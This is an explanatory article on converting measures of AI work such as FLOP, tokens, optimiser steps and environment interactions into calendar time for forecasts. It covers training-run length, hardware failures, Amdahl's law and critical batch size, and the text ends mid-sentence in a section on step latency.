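# Converting between measures of AI work and calendar time in forecasts of AI progress and deployment

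## Units of AI work and calendar time

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their work in several units, including arithmetic operations, pieces of text, updates to a model and actions in a simulator, but forecasts and policies require dates. To convert these units into dates, a forecaster must know how fast the work goes, how much of it has to happen in order, and how much time is spent waiting. The total is calendar time, which is measured by dates and includes all waiting between pieces of work. Wall-clock time is only the elapsed time of one job, such as a training run, from start to finish.

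### How a language model comes into use

Most of these units come from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Training means adjusting those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes the usual order of work and warns that the stages often overlap.

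In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect and clean enormous amounts of text, run it through the model, and adjust the parameters slightly each time the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a good assistant, so developers refine it through post-training. One important form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In maths and programming, the score can depend on whether the answer is right. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, and deploy it inside the company, to outside customers,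 or both.

The date a model arrived depends on which stage of this path one counts, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 illustrates. After pretraining and post-training, Anthropic ran most of its evaluations on the final snapshots, which are saved copies of the model. The card also describes employees' own use of the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released it in two forms with the same parameters: Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of vetted partners. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's engineers were completing large software migrations with the next versions during prerelease testing.

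### What one unit of each kind is

The smallest unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2026) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number computers use for decimals. A petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) of them. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas the FLOP *per second* that chip makers advertise is a speed. The similar abbreviations cause a lot of confusion. Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it, as the research group Epoch AI explains of its own database in *Estimation*. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the rule of thumb that a single pass of data through a model takes roughly two operations for every connection in it.

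A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, roughly a short word or part of one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures the size of a training dataset by the number of tokens the model processes during training, so a page it processes twice counts twice.

An optimiser step is one update of the model's parameters, made after processing one batch of data. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) converts between operations, tokens and steps to give competing model designs equal compute budgets. For a budget of *C* FLOP, with *F* FLOP per token and *B* tokens per batch, the number of complete steps is *C*/(*B* × *F*), rounded down, and the number of tokens is *B* times the number of steps. The paper's small reference model uses 1,037,893,632 FLOP per token and has a budget of about 1.56 × 10<sup>19</sup>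 FLOP, enough for 15 billion tokens. With an illustrative batch size of 500,000 tokens, that would be 30,000 optimiser steps.

The same paper also sets time limits. A candidate design's optimiser step may take at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline's on the same hardware, and the candidate must reach each quarter mark of its training within 1.2 times the baseline's elapsed time. Some arithmetic runs inefficiently on real chips, so a design can fail these checks even if it needs no more operations than the baseline.

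An environment interaction is one action by a model in a game, simulator, computer or physical setting, together with the response it gets. For example, a model learning to program might edit a file, run the tests and get the result, all as one interaction. Much of the delay can come from outside the model. If the tests take twenty minutes, the interaction takes at least twenty minutes, however fast the chips running the model are.

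Reasoning is also measured in tokens. Running a trained model is called inference, and many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Each new token in the chain depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate them in order, which is called serial inference. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can process a whole passage at once. A billion tokens of reasoning in one unbroken chain therefore take far longer than a billion tokens of training text.

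### Effective compute

Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute, and partly because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less. Effective compute combines these gains by multiplying training compute by a factor for how efficiently current algorithms use it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a model that uses twice the compute of an earlier one, with algorithms that need half the compute for the same performance. Its effective compute is four times that of the earlier model.

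*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the factor exactly. If training with an old algorithm takes compute *C* to reach some level of performance, and a new algorithm takes only *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is written as a function of *C* because it can depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes an example from that research, comparing a modern transformer (the design behind most language models) with the older LSTM design. The transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Some of the progress that seems to come from many new inventions may therefore come from a few old ones whose gains increase as training runs get larger.

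"The same performance" also requires a measure of performance. Researchers have often used pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts unseen text, but that misses whatever post-training adds. METR instead asked its forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value, and to assume that a team with the older algorithms would have about three months to adapt them to the larger amount of compute. Economic value is closer to what most people care about, but it is much harder to measure.

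Effective compute can be converted into dates only through a trend, because no chip has a speed in effective compute. The trend is very uncertain. One guess, from Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If hardware doesn't grow, a goal that needs a thousandfold gain in efficiency is three years away at tenfold a year, ten years away at twofold, and about 21 months away at fiftyfold.

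Some economists use "effective compute" differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines it as the research labour that AI models supply when they run on a given stock of chips. This definition concerns the use of models, while the one above concerns their training.

### From work to time

For a single job the basic conversion is:

calendar time = work ÷ rate + waiting

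Real jobs never reach a chip's peak speed, and the share they do reach is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would complete the 1.56 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP budget from above in just under 11 hours. If the job first waits three days for the chip to come free, calendar time is about 83 hours, and a chip twice as fast would save less than six hours.

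The word "rate" can also blur the difference between throughput, the work finished per unit of time, and latency, the delay before one piece of work finishes. A hypothetical data centre that serves 1,000 conversations at once and writes 50 tokens a second in each has a throughput of 50,000 tokens a second, but a chain of thought 10,000 tokens long takes 200 seconds. Doubling the machines would let the data centre serve 2,000 conversations at once, but each chain of thought would still take 200 seconds. Other methods can reduce latency, usually at a higher price. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that writes tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly and costs twice as much per token.

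Parallel work can be spread over more machines, while each piece of serial work needs the result of the one before. Pretraining contains both. Thousands of chips can share the tokens of one batch, but each optimiser step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, including examples from mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, are inherently serial, and that no way of dividing them up can efficiently remove the chain of dependent steps.

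Research as a whole also has steps that must happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone must find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times over. AI experiments also have this "serial depth". More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but shortening any one experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell's second limit is coordination, since a million automated researchers help only to the extent that they can avoid duplicating work and use one another's results. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how tight these limits are in practice.

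### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, gave his name to the formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. If 90% of a 100-day job runs 50 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 1.8 and the other 10 stay the same. The job then takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster overall. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave those 10 days unchanged, so the speed-up for this job can never exceed tenfold. The waiting time in the earlier conversion is part of the share that does not speed up.

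The overall speedup is much smaller when *p* is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI-assisted chip design, assumes for illustration that engineers spend 20% of their time producing a candidate design. An AI tool that does this 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and the ceiling is 1.25 however fast the tool is. The paper also points out that real workflows are not a neat sequence, and that *p* grows if the AI also helps with specifying, debugging or checking the design. The main way to misuse the law is to set *p* from today's tools and then treat the ceiling as permanent.

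*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to AI agents, treating human thinking about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the portion that does not shrink. It also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on more work in the same time. Similarly, a laboratory might run ten times as many experiments a month without any of them finishing sooner. Whether that brings a forecast date forward depends on whether progress was limited by the number of experiments or by how long each one takes.

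*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI progress through milestones such as a "superhuman coder" and a "superhuman AI researcher". The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* objected that tasks outside those job descriptions would slow progress after each milestone. Its author partly conceded the point in *Updates from Comments on “AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law”*, because the forecasters had meant the milestones more broadly, with those tasks included. On that reading, the slow tasks no longer limit progress after a milestone, but they may well delay the milestone itself, and the author considered raising the estimated time to reach it.

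### Trained, able, widely used

A sentence such as "AI will do bookkeeping by 2029" could be a forecast of three quite different things.

If a forecast is about when someone will train a sufficiently powerful model, the natural units are operations and effective compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is an example. It calculates the physical FLOP available in each year from training spending and hardware prices, adjusts for algorithmic progress, and compares the result with an estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative AI. It then gives a probability that someone trains one in that year.

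A forecast might also be about when a model will be able to do bookkeeping. Models can gain an ability well after pretraining, through reinforcement learning or better surrounding software, without a new base model. Forecasters often track ability using the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Test results may overstate a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems often perform impressively in controlled evaluations but worse in real conditions.

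The forecaster might instead mean that most firms will actually use AI to do their bookkeeping. For that to happen, a company has to release the trained model, and customers have to buy it, connect it to their records and decide how far to trust it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause can delay wide use by months, even though the model is finished and perhaps already in heavy use inside the company that made it.

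## Training compute and the length of a training run

A pretraining run is the easiest job to convert into time, because a developer can work out the number of operations before starting. The formula is:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations one chip could perform per second, and time is in seconds. A developer who knows everything except the time can find it by dividing the training compute by the product of the other terms. The result includes only running time, so stops for repairs have to be added separately.

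### A worked case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. It is well behind the best models now, but Meta published almost all the numbers the formula needs. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pretraining took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in the number format Meta used. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster performs

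16,384 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.40 ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second,

and dividing 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> by that gives about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches the compute figure. The 40% is close to the utilisation Meta measured, which was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a late stage when the model trained on much longer passages. Utilisation fell slightly on the larger cluster because Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens, which left each group of chips with a smaller portion.

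The number of chips is the least certain input, because Meta's figure of 16,384 is a maximum and part of the run used half as many. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips, ten more than the formula gives. Interruptions could explain most of the gap, and the reported chip-hours may also include some work outside pretraining. The 78 days also assumes that Meta used all 16,384 chips throughout. If Meta had spent a quarter of the chip-hours on 8,192 chips (an illustrative share), the run would have lasted 98 days.

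### What failures add

In an ordinary large run, the chips work in lockstep and exchange results at every optimiser step, so one broken chip can stop all the others. The software must then replace the faulty machine, reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) and redo the work done since.

Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. Of these, 47 were for planned maintenance or changes by the operators. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of them. Automatic recovery worked well enough that engineers had to make major interventions only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went to useful training, so the interruptions took up less than five and a half of the 54 days. Midday heat also made the chips' speed vary by 1–2% over the day.

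Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's runs on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of their time on useful training. They estimate that on 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes and an ordinary restart takes up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44% useful time. Part of the delay comes from reconnecting the chips, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds on 98,000.

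To reduce this lost time, Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. This cuts the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raises useful time to 80%. The amount of data processed per step then varies, which could harm the model. They found no significant harm, but they extrapolated this from experiments on only 256 chips.

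For the Llama run, for example, the 68 days of training become 75 on 16,384 chips with 90% useful time. On 100,000 chips at the same utilisation, the training itself would take only 11 days, but the run would take 25 days with ordinary restarts and 14 with the new method. Six times as many chips would therefore make the run three times as fast with ordinary restarts and 5.4 times as fast with the new method.

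### Longer runs on larger clusters

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. By the formula, that growth has to come from more chips, faster chips, higher utilisation or longer runs. Epoch AI has estimated how much each contributed among leading models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of compute growth |
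|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

Each factor's share is based on the logarithm of its growth rate, because the factors multiply. Utilisation may also have improved, by a factor of around 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.17-fold yearly growth in compute over the same period, because the data for each factor come from different sets of models.

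Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) for a more recent and narrower group, the five largest language models at any time since 2020. At that rate, run length would increase from 90 days to 176 days in two years.

Google trained a system on 800 chips in 2016, and Meta trained one on 16,384 in 2024, more than 20 times as many (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million.

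At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could in principle supply all the compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 18 hours. Training runs are unlikely to become that short, because companies divide a site between many jobs and use extra capacity to train bigger models, and because developers can split each batch of data between chips only so finely.

### Why a run can be too long

Developers can get more compute without extra chips by training for longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that this stops helping beyond a certain length, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer who starts a very long run today may end up with a worse model than one who waits, buys better chips and trains for a shorter time.

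Their basic model has a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, *T*. The developer spends the whole budget on chips on the starting day, *S*, and keeps the same chips until the end. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, from an initial level *H*<sub>0</sub>. The total compute per dollar by the deadline is then speed multiplied by time:

*F*(*S*) = *H*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gS*</sup> × (*T* − *S*)

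A later start means faster chips but less time to use them. To find the best start, set the derivative with respect to *S* to zero:

*H*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gS*</sup> × [*g*(*T* − *S*) − 1] = 0

which gives *T* − *S* = 1/*g*. The best run lasts 1/*g* years, whatever the deadline is.

If a developer postpones the start by one day, the chips get better by a fraction *g*/365, but a run planned to last *L* years loses one of its 365 × *L* days. When *L* is greater than 1/*g*, the gain is larger than the loss and the developer should wait.

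Better algorithms enter the same way, because what the developer really wants is effective compute. Their growth rate adds to that of the hardware. Epoch AI's 2025 update assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Converting these multiples into continuous rates takes a natural logarithm:

*L* = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

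The 2022 report worked through several cases with slower algorithmic progress, and in some of them the developer's budget also grew with time:

| What improves while the developer waits | *g* per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

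The report's conclusion still lists the shortest of these as 2.5 months, but that figure was a calculation error, which Epoch AI corrected to 6.5 months in June 2023. The unrounded figure for chips alone is 3.55 years.

The 8.6-month estimate is best compared with the 1.2-year case, since both count chips and algorithms but not budgets. Almost all of the difference comes from algorithms, which the 2022 report assumed were improving only about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months around the 8.6-month estimate. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4 times a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, but the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, which is wide for a policy that depends on the date.

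Newer hardware figures barely change the result. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would lower the limit from 8.6 to 8.0 months. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. With a tenfold gain each year, which Epoch AI's newsletter offered as a guess, the limit would be about 4.4 months.

Another reason not to read 8.6 months as a prediction of how long runs will be is that the formula's peak is quite flat. With the same growth rates and deadline, a three-month run still gets 67% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, and a 4.3-month run gets 82%. A company that wants to hurry or keep its plans flexible therefore gives up fairly little by choosing a run well short of 8.6 months. Longer runs also get less effective compute, with a 17-month run getting 74%.

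### Do the premises hold?

The fixed deadline is the most obviously artificial part of the argument, since developers can usually let a promising run continue for another month. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest model released in a given quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. Competition therefore acts as a deadline even if no company sets one. This reasoning holds if the companies have similar budgets, but a company with three times its rivals' money could train for the wrong length of time and still have the largest model. Developers also seem to care less about compute per dollar than about whether further improvement is worth the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, which tends to make runs shorter than the limit.

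A related weakness is that the model counts the full price of the chips against a single run, even though a company can later train its next model on them, use them to serve customers, or rent them out. Buying chips late is therefore much less wasteful than the formula implies. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that a developer renting its chips would do best to wait until close to the deadline and then rent an enormous number for a short time. They mostly set this case aside because the companies that train the largest models have tended to own their hardware.

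Sevilla and colleagues argue that, with a fixed budget, a developer gains nothing by pausing a training run at a checkpoint and resuming it on better hardware. They reason that there is one best time to spend the money, and any dollar held back for later chips buys less computing before the deadline.

If a developer's budget grows during the run, the developer can buy new chips and add them to the cluster, so there is no need to delay the start until the budget is larger. Budget growth then drops out of the formula, and the best run length with improving chips and growing budgets goes from 9.1 months back up to 3.6 years. The developer still has a reason to wait for better algorithms, because the training recipe is mostly fixed at the start. Epoch AI added a case with all of these features in May 2026, and the best run in that case lasts 10.2 months.

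The objection is strong against the 6.5-month figure but much weaker against the 8.6-month figure, which already leaves budgets out. Epoch AI left them out because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips in the middle of a run.

Developers can also change parts of the recipe during a run. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta changed the data mix several times, adding more recent web pages and more mathematics, and removing material found to be low quality. As an illustration, if developers could apply half of the algorithmic gains (in logarithmic terms) to a run already under way, the best length would rise from 8.6 to about 11 months at the same growth rates. Developers can even start a new run from an old model, which makes it unclear when the run began.

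The remaining premise is that progress is steady, which is false for hardware over periods as short as a training run. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. New generations come only every year or two, so a developer who waits two months will often get the same chip.

But when a new generation of chips is close, waiting can yield far more training than the smooth formula suggests. Suppose the deadline is twelve months away and a chip with twice the performance per dollar is due in four months. Starting now yields twelve months of training at today's speed, while waiting yields eight months at double speed, the equivalent of sixteen. If the new chip is seven months away, waiting yields the equivalent of only ten, and the developer should start now. Sevilla and colleagues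 expected jumps like this to move the best length by a few months without overturning the conclusion, which seems right, since the limit already has a range of 6 to 14 months. They also thought uncertainty would favour shorter runs, since a company that can't predict next year's chips would rather not tie up its money for so long.

### What past runs look like

In spring 2023, students working with Epoch AI's researchers checked the argument against records of training runs. They began with 746 runs and dropped all but 95, usually because nobody had recorded how long the run took.

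The longest of these training runs, in 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded the tightest limit tested, 5.4 months, but was within all the looser ones. Its consistency with the looser limits is weak evidence for the theory behind them, because almost any theory that predicts runs of less than a year would also fit.

The students also checked whether developers had made the choices the model describes, and found that they mostly hadn't. The average run used chips that had been on the market for about two and a half years, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. If developers had to choose between a longer run and better chips, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were only four runs. Longer runs did get more compute per dollar, even among the larger runs, so developers could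 apparently have got more compute for their money by training for longer. That correlation is partly built in, because compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by training time, and run lengths varied enormously.

People at EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they did not plan around future hardware because improvements were too hard to predict. The students ended up more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths. They still found the model's limits on run length plausible. Based on the data alone, they suggested a rough limit of about six months for runs before 2030.

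This is strong evidence that developers don't consciously optimise in this way, but weaker evidence about the largest runs today. The students' sample of "larger" runs began at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used 380,000 times as much. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on a cluster has more reason to think about timing than an academic group with a few old chips. A limit can also hold without anyone calculating it, if developers who exceed it keep finding that a competitor's newer model is better.

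### If runs stop getting longer

Training compute can keep growing after runs stop getting longer, but it loses one source of growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth of frontier training compute at 4.8-fold a year on the historical trend, and 3.2-fold a year if every run lasts exactly one year. A hundredfold increase takes about 2.9 years at the faster rate and 4.0 at the slower one, so a forecast that extrapolates the old trend past the limit would predict that increase about a year too early. Developers could avoid the slowdown only by adding computing power faster than before, either by building large clusters sooner or by spreading one run over several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

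## Tokens, optimiser steps and the limits of parallel training

The compute formula implies that doubling the number of chips halves the length of a run. In practice, two runs with the same training compute can take very different times, because the work comes in optimiser steps and each step has to wait for the one before it. Leaving out interruptions, two equations describe a run:

tokens = optimiser steps × batch size

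wall-clock time = optimiser steps × time per step

A hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters and 100 layers. Each layer is one stage of the model's calculation and needs the output of the layer before it. The developer trains the model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million tokens, which takes 937,500 steps. At 5 seconds a step, the run lasts 54 days. Training at that pace requires about 19,400 H100s at 40% utilisation.

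With batches of 4 million tokens, the same compute is divided into 3.75 million steps. Each step has a quarter of the work and takes about 1.25 seconds on the same chips, so the run still lasts 54 days. Batch size matters when the developer buys more chips. Suppose each step takes at least one second because the chips need that long to exchange results. The run with small batches then lasts at least 43 days, while the run with large batches could finish in 11 days.

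A developer with extra chips can therefore shorten each step by dividing the same batch among more chips, or take fewer steps by using bigger batches, but both methods have limits.

### Fewer steps with bigger batches

At each step, the training software averages over the examples in a batch to estimate how to adjust every parameter. When the batch is small, this estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes the step about twice as useful. Once the batch is very large, the estimate is already accurate, so doubling it again doubles the computation but barely improves the step.

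McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced the idea of a critical batch size between these extremes. They described the trade-off with the formula

(*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> − 1) × (*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

*S* is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and *E* is the number of examples it processes on the way, which for a language model means tokens. *S*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest steps that could reach that level, using enormous batches, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest examples, using tiny ones. The critical batch size, *B*<sub>crit</sub>, is *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>. Since *E* equals *S* times the batch size *B*, the formula can also be written as a pair:

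*S* = *S*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub>/*B*)

*E* = *E*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B*/*B*<sub>crit</sub>)

When *B* equals *B*<sub>crit</sub>, both brackets equal 2, so the balanced run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

Suppose the invented run is at exactly this point, with a critical batch size of 16 million tokens. The table shows the effect of changing the batch size and the number of chips together, so that each step still takes 5 seconds. The runs in all rows reach the same performance.

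| Batch size (tokens) | Chips | Tokens processed | Steps | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | ¼ × | 9.4 trillion | 2,344,000 | 136 |
| 16 million | 1 × | 15 trillion | 937,500 | 54 |
| 64 million | 4 × | 37.5 trillion | 586,000 | 34 |
| 256 million | 16 × | 127.5 trillion | 498,000 | 29 |

Using sixteen times as many chips cuts training time by less than half, and no batch size would bring it below 27 days. Most of the extra arithmetic is used to process tokens that a run with smaller batches would not need.

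McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula on image recognition, games and a small language model, and it fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to at least 10 million observations for a system learning the video game Dota 2, and it tended to grow by a factor of ten or more during a run. The researchers could predict the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten from the noise in the estimated adjustments.

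### How the critical batch size grows

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the critical batch size grows with models and datasets. If it stayed fixed, ten times as much data would mean ten times as many sequential steps.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effects of model size and data by training language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. With the amount of data held at about 3 billion tokens, larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones. When they instead trained one 302-million-parameter model on more data, its critical batch size rose roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, *D*:

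critical batch size = 22.91 × *D*<sup>0.47</sup> tokens

By this law, ten times as much data allows batches 3 times as large, so the run needs only 3.4 times as many steps. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found almost the same exponent, 0.46, with a different training method and dataset, and that model size made no difference. A developer in a hurry may therefore do better with a smaller model and more data, since each step is quicker and the batches can be larger. In one comparison using large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter took less compute and less time than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20.

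For the 15 trillion tokens of the invented run, Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of 36 million tokens. Their definition allows only 20% more data than the most efficient run, while the 2018 definition allows 100% more. Under the 2018 formula, a 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of *B*<sub>crit</sub>, so the equivalent *B*<sub>crit</sub> would be about 180 million tokens. Both numbers are big extrapolations, since the experiments behind the law used at most about 25 billion tokens.

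There is also evidence that the critical batch size stops growing during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained saved copies of the open models OLMo 1B and 7B, taken from different points in training, for another 2 billion tokens at various batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This critical size began near zero, rose quickly, then levelled off at around 17 million tokens in both models. The researchers were unsure whether this pattern could produce the square-root law. If the plateau persists in longer runs, the law will overestimate how far frontier developers can enlarge their batches.

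A batch that is too large early in training may be fine later, so developers can start with a small batch and increase it during the run. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice while training a 1-billion-parameter model. They used 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly better loss. The same saving would cut the invented run from 54 days to 31, if the developer had enough extra chips to keep each step at 5 seconds. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run of 2.07 trillion tokens in which the batch grew from 1 million to 25 million tokens, past the 17-million plateau. This is weak evidence against the plateau, because a run can use a batch that large and still waste some data.

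Later work has challenged the 2018 theory more than the general idea of diminishing returns. For the OLMo models, the noise measurement underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that under the formula a batch of one is most efficient, whereas in experiments the best batch size grows with the amount of data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a more serious failure of the theory in runs that hold the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) constant for most of training, as many developers now do. Past a certain level of performance, increasing the batch size up to some optimum reduced both the steps and the tokens needed. Their models had at most 1 billion parameters.

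The limit also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns the estimated adjustments into new parameters. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP came third. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports using another optimiser, Muon, to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, with batches twice as large as those of a baseline that used the older AdamW. Doubling the batch on the same data halves the number of steps, so changing the optimiser can shorten the longest chain of dependent work in pretraining. A forecast that fixes the critical batch size at today's value will probably overestimate how long future runs must take.

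### What sets the time of one step

Each step takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 3.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per step in the invented run. Adding chips reduces the time spent on this arithmetic in proportion, but it also splits the work into smaller pieces, and the time spent on the other parts of the step doesn't shrink as fast.

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before multiplying them. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with side *d* takes about 2*d*<sup>3</sup> operations but moves only about 3*d*<sup>2</sup> numbers. Halving *d* therefore cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the memory traffic only fourfold. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, if the grids are smaller than roughly 900 by 900, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time because data doesn't arrive fast enough.

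Chips also have to exchange results, in a pattern that depends on how the developer divides the work. Each group of chips can process different tokens from the batch (data parallelism) and share its results once per step. A developer can also give different layers to different chips (pipeline parallelism) or split individual layers between chips (tensor parallelism). Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication. Large runs combine these methods. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the developers of Falcon-180B, an open language model, used 64-way data parallelism with eight-way pipeline and eight-way tensor parallelism, a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

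The last part is latency. However small it is, a multiplication on an A100, the chip before the H100, takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, and a message between machines takes at least about one. These delays hardly matter today, when a typical multiplication in a large run takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. They would matter if developers cut the work fine enough, because the layers have to run in order. Each step goes forward through the layers to make predictions and back through them to work out the adjustments. With two multiplications per layer in each direction, the shortest possible step is

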